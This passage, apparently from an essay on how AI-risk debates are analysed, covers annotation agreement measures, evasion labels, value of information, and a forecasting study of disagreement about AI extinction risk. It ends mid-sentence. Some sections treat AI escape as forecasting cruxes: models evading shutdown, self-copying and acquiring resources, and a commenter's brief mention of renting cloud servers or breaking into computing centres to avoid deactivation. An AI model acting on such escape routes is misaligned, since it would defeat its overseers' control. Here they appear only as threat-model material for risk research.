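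Another problem is that the interviews took place at different times, going back to 2018. The comparison is between the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins in episode 208 and the AI researcher Stuart Russell in episode 9. A claim about what AI can currently do may have been true when one speaker made it and false when the other denied it. Some of the factual roots may therefore come from the gap between interviews, and the two speakers might have agreed if they had spoken in the same week.

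The study can suggest where arguments conflict for thousands of pairs of people. It can't detect a reply that fails to address the other person's argument, because its data contain no replies. The guests were answering only Fridman, and the summaries leave him out.

Leaving out Fridman's questions also changes how some premises read. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligence would destroy civilisation, Yampolskiy asked what time frame he meant, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy then spoke of software that must have no bugs "for a hundred years or more". In the extracted chain, the hundred years appear as part of Yampolskiy's own argument that safety is impossible. Nobody had asked LeCun about a hundred-year period when he called the risks manageable.

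Fridman also asked Yampolskiy how such a mass killing could happen. Yampolskiy replied that nobody can predict what a smarter system will do, so Fridman was really asking how Yampolskiy himself would do it, which he thought less interesting. Some listeners will consider this a sound objection and others an evasion. When Fridman suggested that early systems might be kept safe as they improved, Yampolskiy answered that nobody had made any system safe so far. That answer may reject the suggestion, or it may not address the part about gradual improvement. An analyst needs both the question and the answer to code either reply, but the summaries preserve only the answer.

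## Measuring whether a reply answers the point

Readers of the Munk Debate disagreed about which remarks were beside the point, and without shared labels nobody could measure how much they disagreed. Researchers who study political interviews and broadcast debates measure such disagreement through controlled annotation. They train several coders to use a fixed set of labels, have them label the same exchanges independently, and calculate inter-annotator agreement.

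### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders each read the same 100 replies and mark every one as responsive or non-responsive, with these invented results:

| | Coder 2: responsive | Coder 2: non-responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: responsive | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder 1: non-responsive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 replies, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls 90 percent of the replies responsive. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "responsive" 81 percent of the time and both "non-responsive" 1 percent of the time, for an agreement of 82 percent. Kappa, the usual chance-corrected score, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

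κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. If half the replies had been non-responsive, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

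The lower figure is fair in this example, because each coder lists ten replies that missed the point but only five are on both lists. An analyst looking for where the speakers talked past each other would get rather different answers from the two coders.

Coders can agree consistently and still be wrong, and kappa measures only their consistency. Two coders who both sympathise with Bengio could agree perfectly that Mitchell kept changing the subject, even if she hadn't. A study of an AI risk debate would therefore need coders who disagree about AI risk. A low kappa could then come from mistakes, which training can reduce, or from passages that have two valid readings.

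### Linking each move to its target

Inference Anchoring Theory is a scheme for recording how each thing a speaker says relates to what came before. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) applies it to 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which members of the public question a panel of politicians and other public figures.

An analyst using the scheme draws a diagram with two sides. The right side has the locutions, the stretches of speech in the order the speakers produced them. The left side has the propositions they express, reworded so that each makes sense on its own. Links between the two sides record what the speaker was doing, such as asserting, asking, challenging or disagreeing. The analyst then connects propositions to show that one gives a reason for another (inference), is incompatible with it (conflict), or restates it (rephrase). Each connection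 must be traceable to the moment in the dialogue when somebody made it, so the analyst can't mark a conflict between two speakers' incompatible claims if neither speaker opposes the other's.

In one episode from November 2021, an audience member asked whether the pledges at that month's climate conference, made without the likes of Russia, India and China, were "a glimmer of hope or more blah blah blah". Fiona Bruce, the presenter, passed the question to the panellist Paul Polman. He called it pertinent and said the big countries had to be fully on board. But he said the situation was a little better than the question suggested, since before Covid people had worried that nobody was serious about the Paris Agreement. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues code his opening as a restatement of the question, with the point about big countries as support. They code "a little better" as an attack on the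 question's gloomy message, and the remark about Covid as support for the attack. They leave out Bruce's "Paul", which only manages the conversation.

Ben's reply "we'll switch it off" would have a conflict link to Ana's claim that people won't be able to control the AI. His remark about curing diseases would have its own proposition but no link to anything Ana said, so a non-responsive reply appears in the diagram as a missing line. A straw man is harder to see because the scheme has no label for whether a person holds the view attributed to them. When Ana says, "So you think every machine we build will be safe", the scheme treats this as an assertive question, which states something and asks the other person to confirm it.

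The corpus contains 19,842 locutions and about 280,000 words. More than 60 students took a 15-hour training course, and the 38 best did the annotation. To measure agreement, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues picked four excerpts at random from each episode and had a second team member annotate them too. The two sets of annotations scored 0.56 on the CASS measure, which combines scores for how the coders divided up the speech, how they connected the claims, and what they thought each speaker was doing. The researchers consider this moderate agreement. A smaller corpus on the 2016 US election had scored 0.75 on the same measure, and they attribute the difference to their larger and less evenly experienced team.

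A CASS score of 0.56 does not mean quite the same thing as a kappa of 0.56 on the scale above. CASS also combines several tasks, so it does not show how well the coders agreed about conflicts between speakers, which is what matters for finding missed replies.

The corpus has 2,353 questions, of which only 899 have a link to an answer. Some of the others were rhetorical or were really statements, but 1,177 of the 2,353 were plain requests for information or opinion. Even if all 899 linked answers were to these requests, 278 of them, or nearly a quarter, would have no linked answer. A missing link doesn't prove that a panellist dodged the question. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues describe Polman's reply as a restatement and an attack, without mentioning an answer link, yet he obviously addressed what he was asked.

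Conflicts between speakers are surprisingly rare. In 636 of the 976 conflicts, speakers contradict something they have just said themselves, as when a journalist reports a government policy and calls it absurd. That leaves 340 between different speakers, or about 11 an episode, and only 117 of these are between two panellists. The programme picks panellists who are likely to disagree, so the low count may mean that they seldom engage with one another. But the coders also had instructions to reconstruct as little as possible, which would hide disagreements over unstated premises. Ana and Ben's root disagreement, about whether an AI could stop people from switching it off, was over a proposition that neither had stated. So a diagram of an AI risk debate could have few lines between the two sides even if the speakers understood each other well.

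### Clear, ambivalent and evasive answers

Interviews are easier to label because the question is on record. A 2024 dataset contains about 3,400 question-answer pairs from interviews with US presidents between 2006 and 2023, each labeled for how clearly the answer gave the requested information. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built programs to predict these labels. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applies the same labels to 3,574 pairs from the press conferences, interviews and declarations of five Romanian presidents.

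The three clarity labels divide into nine evasion labels. The invented answers below all respond to the question "Could an advanced AI stop people from switching it off?"

| Clarity | Evasion label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "No, it couldn't." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Every data centre has a power cable." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Some machines are harder to switch off than others." |
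| Ambivalent | Partial | "Not if it ran on a single computer." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What worries me about off switches is who gets to hold them." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "We've hired some wonderful people this year." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I'd rather not speculate." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "What do you mean by advanced?" |

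Coders choose one of the nine evasion labels, and the clarity label follows from it. The scheme has them judge whether an answer can be taken in only one way or in several, rather than whether it is valid, because readers of a vague answer tend to find in it what they already expect. The same precaution makes sense for debates about AI, since verdicts on the Munk Debate closely followed readers' sympathies.

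In each country, three coders independently labelled a common set of about 300 pairs. Their kappas were:

| | American presidents | Romanian presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (three labels) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Evasion (nine labels) | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The American coders could easily tell clear replies from clear non-replies (kappa 0.97), but had more trouble telling ambivalent replies from clear replies (0.65) and from clear non-replies (0.71). In the Romanian data, kappa was 0.88 for claims of ignorance but only 0.36, the lowest of any label, for deflection, which is one of the labels closest to a non-responsive reply.

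In an example from Ștefan and Nisioi, a Romanian president was asked whether forests were a matter of national security. He answered that he believed they were a matter of national spirit, and that he was therefore very confident things would change for the better. The official label is deflection, since he moves to another point without saying yes or no, but a coder could also reasonably interpret his answer as an implicit no.

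It isn't clear why the Romanian coders agreed more. Ștefan and Nisioi discarded questions with several parts, whereas the American team used ChatGPT to split them. But the American coders agreed about as well on multi-part questions as on single ones, so this probably explains little. The Romanian coders took a screening quiz and, over five weeks of work, met an expert three times to settle disagreements and borderline cases. They were also all women aged 22 to 24 with undergraduate training in psychology. Practice, discussion and similar backgrounds can raise kappa, but a group that has worked out its own way of handling borderline cases may not agree with another group.

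### How well models apply the labels

Thomas and colleagues scored the competition by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best program reached 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on evasion. On evasion, the runner-up reached 0.61 and the median was about 0.52. An evasion label counted as correct if any annotator had chosen it, so even the 0.68 reflects lenient scoring.

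The winning team worked on the nine evasion labels first and derived the three clarity labels from them. Identifying the type of evasion apparently helps a model detect evasion. Similarly, a person who tries to explain how a reply missed the point may realize that the reply did address it.

*AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the program that came second on clarity, with a score of 0.85. The program prompts a language model for a label and a confidence level. If the confidence is below 95 percent, further prompts check whether a reply labelled clear has several interpretations, or whether one labelled ambivalent answers the question in its first substantive sentence. In a test on 308 pairs, using a different model from the one in the competition, the program made 76 errors. It mistook an ambivalent reply for a clear reply 42 times (55 percent of the errors) and a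 clear reply for an ambivalent one 22 times. It confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply only twice.

The program mistook 42 of 206 ambivalent answers for clear replies (20 percent) and 22 of 79 clear replies for ambivalent answers (28 percent). The first mistake was more frequent only because the test included many more ambivalent answers. If anything, the program was slightly more likely to misclassify a clear reply, so these figures don't show that models are too ready to classify answers as clear. Kawada does mention evidence that training can make models favor agreeable readings over true ones. Like the human coders, the program had trouble telling ambivalent answers from clear ones.

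Ștefan and Nisioi tested newer models, including GPT-5.4. On American interviews it scored 0.63 for evasion and 0.76 for clarity, with clarity derived from the evasion labels. The best scores on Romanian interviews were similar, at 0.68 and 0.76. These results don't show that newer models are worse than the competition's winner, because Ștefan and Nisioi had to use a different set of American pairs. Their own entry scored 0.80 in the competition and 0.71 on that other set, so a gap of several points between two programs means little unless they labelled the same answers. More capable models will probably do better, but their scores will still depend on labels that trained people apply inconsistently.

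### Approving a finished analysis

Agreement was much higher in a study of competitive debating. In *Conch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a program that shows debaters and coaches the structure of a debate. They tried it on three debates, one in Chinese and two in English. One language model divides each transcript into short arguments. Another lists the clash points, the fundamental disagreements from which the smaller ones derive, and marks the arguments in which each comes up.

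Three experts with more than five years of debating experience found that 92.7 percent of the model's assignments of clash points to arguments were correct. Their kappa was 0.95, which is almost perfect agreement, even though the task looks harder than the one on which the presidential coders reached 0.48.

Most of the difference could come from the kind of work the experts did. Suppose a passage has three equally defensible analyses. Two people who each write their own will produce the same one only a third of the time. If they are instead shown any of the three and asked whether it is acceptable, they will both say yes every time. Agreement rises from 33 to 100 percent, though their opinions about the passage haven't changed. Meyer's two reasonable outlines of one passage about AI risk are a real example, since a fair-minded checker would have approved either.

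A finished analysis also influences the person who checks it. Someone who has just read that two arguments clash over "Value Prioritization" will look for that clash and probably find it, and so will the next checker. Thomas and colleagues' American dataset faced a similar risk, because annotators saw ChatGPT's version of each question and answer next to the original. The researchers planted some false versions to test whether the annotators relied on them, and concluded that the annotators didn't.

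Checkers are also better at spotting errors than omissions. The 92.7 percent figure measures precision, the share of the model's assignments that were right, so clashes the model missed don't lower it. Chen and colleagues report essentially no omissions in the paths they traced through each disagreement, but they give no number. Missed clashes are as serious as invented ones for an analyst who wants to know which points a speaker ignored.

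Chen and colleagues describe the experts as both validating the model's results and annotating the debates to create a reference standard. They don't make clear whether the experts wrote their labels before seeing the model's. If kappa refers to verdicts of right or wrong, and the experts accepted about 93 percent of the assignments, they would have agreed about 86 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.95 then means that they agreed on more than 99 percent of verdicts, including on which few assignments were wrong. Three people seem unlikely to agree this closely without discussion or a strong common influence. They did settle on a shared standard after a pilot round, which probably helped.

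The difference between 0.95 here and 0.56 for *Question Time* can't all be due to checking, because the tasks, the coders and the measures differ too. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to give the same passages to two groups and have one write analyses and the other approve them. Until somebody does, a kappa from approval is best read as evidence that the analysis is acceptable, not that others would have arrived at it. The same applies to the human checks in the podcast study.

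The program may still be useful for finding passages to check. One of the debates was on the motion that housing is a guaranteed right. A debate coach thought the diagram had unusually few lines between the two teams, and looked at a clash point that the model had labelled "Interpretation of the motion". One team was arguing that housing *ought* to be a guaranteed right and the other that it already *is* one. Both can be true, so the teams could have accepted each other's main claim. The format may also have contributed to the lack of lines, since the debate consisted of eight long speeches with no quick exchanges. Still, the coach found a probable verbal dispute by starting from missing links and checking the text, which is a reasonable procedure for debates on AI as well.

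Her colleague's judgment of another debate is more open to dispute. The motion was that job prospects should come first when students choose a university subject, and the opposing team said that students should first reflect on what they want to learn. The expert thought this did not rebut the motion, because a materialistic student who reflects will choose by job prospects anyway. That is true of materialistic students, but the reply does bear on the claim for everyone else. A second expert might well have marked it as responsive, but the case study had only one expert judge this debate.

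### From interviews to AI risk debates

No one coded replies this way in the readings of the Munk Debate or in the podcast study, so expectations for AI risk debates have to come from studies of presidents and debating teams. Thomas and colleagues warn that programs trained on presidential interviews may not work even on parliamentary debates or press briefings.

The general procedure would carry over, including labels fixed in advance, independent coders and a separate kappa for each label. The pattern of difficulty probably would too. Coders should easily recognise when a speaker has flatly refused to give a probability, but find it much harder to decide whether a speaker who talks about a related topic has answered the question.

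However, several of the labels would be misleading. The interview scheme suits a president who is likely to know the answer and may not want to give it. When Fridman asked Yampolskiy for a probability, Yampolskiy asked about the time frame. That would count as a request for clarification, and so as a clear non-reply, although Chalmers or CFAR would have recommended asking it. Mitchell's remark that she couldn't possibly say what AI will be like in 500 years would count as a claim of ignorance, also a clear non-reply, though it may be the most accurate answer anyone could give.

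Coders of AI debates would also need more background knowledge. In tests on the American interviews, models did worse on pairs that named a person, and one small model scored 0.20 lower on them, presumably because it often couldn't identify the person. A coder who has never heard of LeCun's design for a subservient AI can't tell whether he answers a worry about control when he mentions it. Byrnes could judge this because he had studied the proposal, but people who have studied it usually have an opinion about AI risk.

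The biggest difference is that debaters mostly reply to claims, and a claim doesn't specify what would count as an answer. Whether a reply answers a claim depends on how the coder reads it, as with Ben's remark about curing diseases. Coders could seem to disagree about whether Ben answered Ana when they only disagree about what Ana meant. A careful study would first measure agreement on what the claim is, then give every coder the same wording of it and measure agreement on whether the reply answers it.

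Fixing the wording may let whoever chooses it decide the result. Coders told to read "poses" in the Munk motion as "will ever pose" would probably mark much of the talk about dates as off the point, while coders told to read it as "will pose by 2050" would mark it as responsive. Agreement within each group could still reach a kappa of 0.9.

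## Testing whether a proposed crux changes anyone's mind

Even if coders agree perfectly about which replies in a debate were responsive, they don't learn whether any of those replies could have changed the other speaker's mind. In CFAR's double-crux technique, people ask themselves whether a proposed crux would change their minds, and answer yes or no. Forecasting researchers ask for probabilities instead, so they can calculate how much a proposed crux matters to each person and sometimes compare the result with how beliefs actually changed.

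### How much an answer is worth

To calculate the value of information of a yes-or-no crux, a researcher needs four numbers from the same person:

- p, the probability the person now gives to the main question, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe
- q, the probability that the answer to the crux is yes
- p₁, the probability the person would give to the main question after a yes
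- p₀, the probability the person would give to it after a no

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of information as the person's present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the answer is known:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is 1 for somebody who gives the main question even odds and 0 for somebody who is certain either way.

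Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and the proposed crux is whether, by 2030, some AI will have evaded a determined attempt to switch it off. She gives this a 20 percent chance. She would go up to 30 percent on a yes and down to 5 percent on a no. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. If they came to more than that, she would be expecting the answer to make her more worried on average, and she should be more worried already. The value of information is

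0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.064 bits

A yes would move Ana from 10 percent to 30 percent, which is closer to even odds, so she would be less sure than she is today. The crux is still somewhat useful to her because she thinks a no is four times as likely, and a no would make her more sure.

Ben puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. He thinks that if an AI dodged one shutdown, the next attempt would succeed, so learning whether such an AI will appear would leave him at 1 percent. The three entropies are therefore equal, and the formula gives zero for any q. Settling the question would change only Ana's estimate, though a moderator could easily mistake it for the crux because she and Ben may disagree strongly about it.

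People with very low estimates can't learn many bits, on average, from any question. Ben's entropy is 0.081, so even learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would give him only 0.081 bits on average. Researchers therefore also report the value of information as a share of the person's entropy. Ana's crux is worth 0.064 of a possible 0.469 bits, or 14 percent.

### Eight weeks of arguing with the other side

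The Forecasting Research Institute has used this measure on a disagreement about AI risk. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two groups had never really engaged. Scott Alexander, for example, suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them.

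The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would shift each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

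The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The group came up with about 250 candidate questions, and participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four.

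| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but this is poor evidence that the arguments worked. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one decided that some of the danger was an AI takeover short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Their median rose while their mean fell, so whether they moved up or down depends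 on the choice of average.

People in other adversarial collaborations don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects. About 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many of the scholars valued the work anyway because it had shown them when each theory holds. The sample excludes people whose collaborations broke down, who would presumably be less positive.

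### Whether the two groups understood each other

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own view with those the other group gave for that view. The lists match fairly well. Sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that people will probably manage to control AI. Concerned participants attributed all four points to them, but omitted or only briefly mentioned the sceptics' points that 2100 is too soon and that nobody has shown that AI would want to harm large numbers of people.

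The sceptics knew that the concerned group thinks AI alignment is hard, progress is fast, companies have reasons to be careless, and base rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this is the point on which Soares rejected the structure of Carlsmith's argument. However, the survey evidence for the argument is one participant's remark that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". The sceptics may have missed it because hardly anyone on the other side put it in a survey answer, although another concerned participant did explain it at length in the discussions.

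These summaries are fairly good evidence that gross misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because each list combines the answers of 11 people. A group could produce a complete list even if most members understood only one or two of the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves. They also did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, although some volunteered that it had not.

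Knowing somebody's argument is also different from answering it. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each group could summarise the other's arguments, but they still write that the groups "often talk past each other". The concerned participants wanted to know which step of their argument was wrong, and the sceptics kept replying that long-term prediction is hard. The sceptics wanted to know exactly how the catastrophe would unfold, and often got more theory. If these replies were non-responsive, it was because the groups disagreed about what an argument about extinction risk should contain.

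### What would move each group

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information and found little overlap between the two groups' lists. For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, Ngo and Shah, would say their own estimate of the risk had halved. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put extinction at 5 percent or more.

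Such a crux can move one side and not the other, as it did with two participants whom the report calls Riley and Claire. Riley, from the concerned group, put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent. Riley gave the question about alignment researchers a 20 percent chance of a yes and would drop to 15 percent if it happened, which implies 33.8 percent if it didn't. The formula gives 0.021 bits, or 2.4 percent of the most Riley could learn. Claire, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001 percent and would not have moved at all. Another sceptic, Gus, said these researchers had not been convincing so far, so a change in their views might not be a reason for Gus to change too, though it would depend on why they had changed.

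Rosenberg and colleagues think these participants were probably treating a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than saying that they would defer to their friends.

Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had no value of information for the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Each person's most informative question was worth a median of only 5 percent of the possible maximum for the concerned group and 10 percent for the sceptics. Ana's invented crux, at 14 percent, would have been unusually good.

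Some events would have moved people a lot but had little value of information because people thought them so unlikely. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AIs killed people in two separate incidents of increasing size by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. CFAR's procedure would count them as cruxes, since people following it don't ask how likely the other answer is. That is reasonable for two people who want to understand each other, but they could wait a long time for such an event to make them agree.

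### The crux that would close 5 percent of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find questions that would reduce disagreement. It is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they both know the answer. The best question by this measure was about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". In 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would have reduced their disagreement more than any other.

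Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes from METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. The question brings them closer on average only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes by a 22 percent chance of a yes, a compromise between the two forecasts, and conclude that the question would remove 5.35 percent of the disagreement on a logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the gap would fall from 22.7 to about 21.7, a 4.6 percent reduction.

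The result depends heavily on whether Yael's 22 percent chance of a yes is right. Yael's estimates are consistent, as Ana's were, so Yael expects to be at 22.9 percent on average after hearing from METR, and therefore expects the gap to stay the same. If Blake's 15 percent is right, the gap will fall by about 8 percent on average. The question helps this pair only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of a yes. It helps more when people disagree about what METR will find. Flint, a sceptic, put the chance of a yes at 1 percent and Riley put it at 55 percent, and the question would remove 23 percent of their disagreement.

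This is a crux for at most one of Blake and Yael, because Blake would hardly move either way. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1 percent chance. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close, while others, such as Zoe, would have been a little reassured that somebody was testing models well enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. A moderator who asked only whether METR's findings matter would hear yes from both groups, even though the same finding would move them in opposite directions.

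### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains (a median of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned). They also gave fairly similar chances that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years, but they spread those chances very differently over time.

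| Median chance of at least one such outcome | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics expected it to take longer because the last few tasks would still need people, robots were progressing slowly, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

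The two groups also disagreed about AI's goals. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reason to take resources from people or to remove them as a threat. Sceptics replied that an AI could have any number of goals, few of which require killing everyone, and that violence takes a lot of resources. The groups differed over how hard it would be to kill every human and how well society would respond to warning signs. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within five years, the concerned group's median was still 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent, so the gap can't be explained by disagreement over whether a few people would survive.

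Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but their underlying disagreement was about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years is about to die out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are. Scarfe and Foster's complaint about the Munk speakers resembled the sceptics' position, and it doesn't fit easily into a list of factual cruxes. Few of these differences are mainly about values, which fits the podcast study's finding that values played a small part in disagreements about existential risk. Some sceptics even said that a 1 percent risk would be high.

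The researchers found that one apparent crux was not a real one. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 percent, with no overlap between the groups. But ten participants thought such growth would raise AI risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. The concerned group was split six to five. Some participants argued that an AI that makes everyone rich must be under control, and others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

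### Objections to the study

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the claim that the concerned group puts more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The reader argued that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If it does so only for AI, that may be special pleading for an idea the group is attached to. Another reader replied in the group's defence that anyone who predicts a break with historical precedent has to argue for it, while a sceptic can simply point to the precedent. The first reader accepted this explanation but thought it weakened the group's case, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. On this view, the argument's failure to persuade people selected for their forecasting record is strong evidence that it isn't good enough.

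That inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that settle within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group, so if failing to persuade opponents counts against an argument, it counts against both sides. It counts less against the sceptics if the concerned participants have more to lose by changing their minds, as the same reader believed.

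Other objections were about wording. For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that seized power and left most people alive would not count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found the focus on extinction misleading. This commenter's numbers were otherwise close to the concerned group's, but they thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction. They also couldn't tell whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people handed decisions to AI advisers that truly served their interests. Another commenter asked what avoiding deactivation involves. It might mean renting space from several cloud providers so that a copy always survives, or breaking into secure computing centres,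 which would be much harder. Blake and Yael may have been answering different questions when they put the probability of METR's finding at 15 and 31.5 percent.

Participants could also picture different events when they imagine that the answer to the same question is yes. Somebody who expects dangerous AI might picture an AI resisting a powerful government that wants to turn it off, while a sceptic pictures a case that barely meets the question's criteria. They would then seem to disagree about what an event means when they had thought of different events.

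The most serious objection to the value of information is that it relies on people predicting how their own minds will change, and Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that they are not very good at this. Concerned participants mostly expected that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. But during the project, three participants lowered their estimates because governments and the public began to take AI risk more seriously. One halved an estimate of 60 percent, partly for this reason.

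Thinking for longer also changed the answers. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37 percent if AIs killed people in two escalating incidents. In hour-long forecasts on the same subject, the figure was 17 percent, below where the median participant had started. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The researchers discarded 13 forecasts, about 2 percent of the total, because they were incoherent. For example, somebody who puts catastrophe at 10 percent can't also think there is a 50 percent chance of an event that would raise it to 30 percent, since that event alone would make the probability of catastrophe at least 15 percent.

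### The questions that have started to settle

Nearly all the questions have a 2030 deadline, so they can resolve yes early but usually can't resolve no yet. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. As Alexander pointed out in his October 2026 letter to Pinker, an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the answer is very probably yes, unless the detailed criteria exclude it on a technicality.

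Both groups should be surprised, but their own forecasts imply they should hardly change their minds about catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was 20 percent if the answer was yes and 23.75 percent if it was no. The sceptical group's medians were 0.12 and 0.10 percent. Asking both groups again would be a good test of the method, because it would show whether they have moved as little as they predicted.

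A forecast from the 2022 tournament can also now be checked. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that its system had reached the gold-medal standard. The experts were closer on this question, while the sceptics were closer on novel mathematics. Everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. The institute leaves open how much a group's accurate predictions for 2030 should increase our trust in its predictions for 2100.

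### Asking language models for informative questions

Twenty-two people needed eight weeks to find a question that might close 5 percent of the gap. If language models could find better ones, an analyst might ask a model what two speakers should be arguing about. Dai and colleagues tested how well eight models pick informative questions, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the prices serve as probabilities.

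For each market question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should settle within a given 30-day window. A separate model determined whether and when the crux settled. Dai and colleagues then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before it settled with the average in the 24 hours after.

History supplies only one answer to each crux, so they could not observe both p₁ and p₀, and the market doesn't give q. They got round this by scoring each move from an old price p to a new price p′ as

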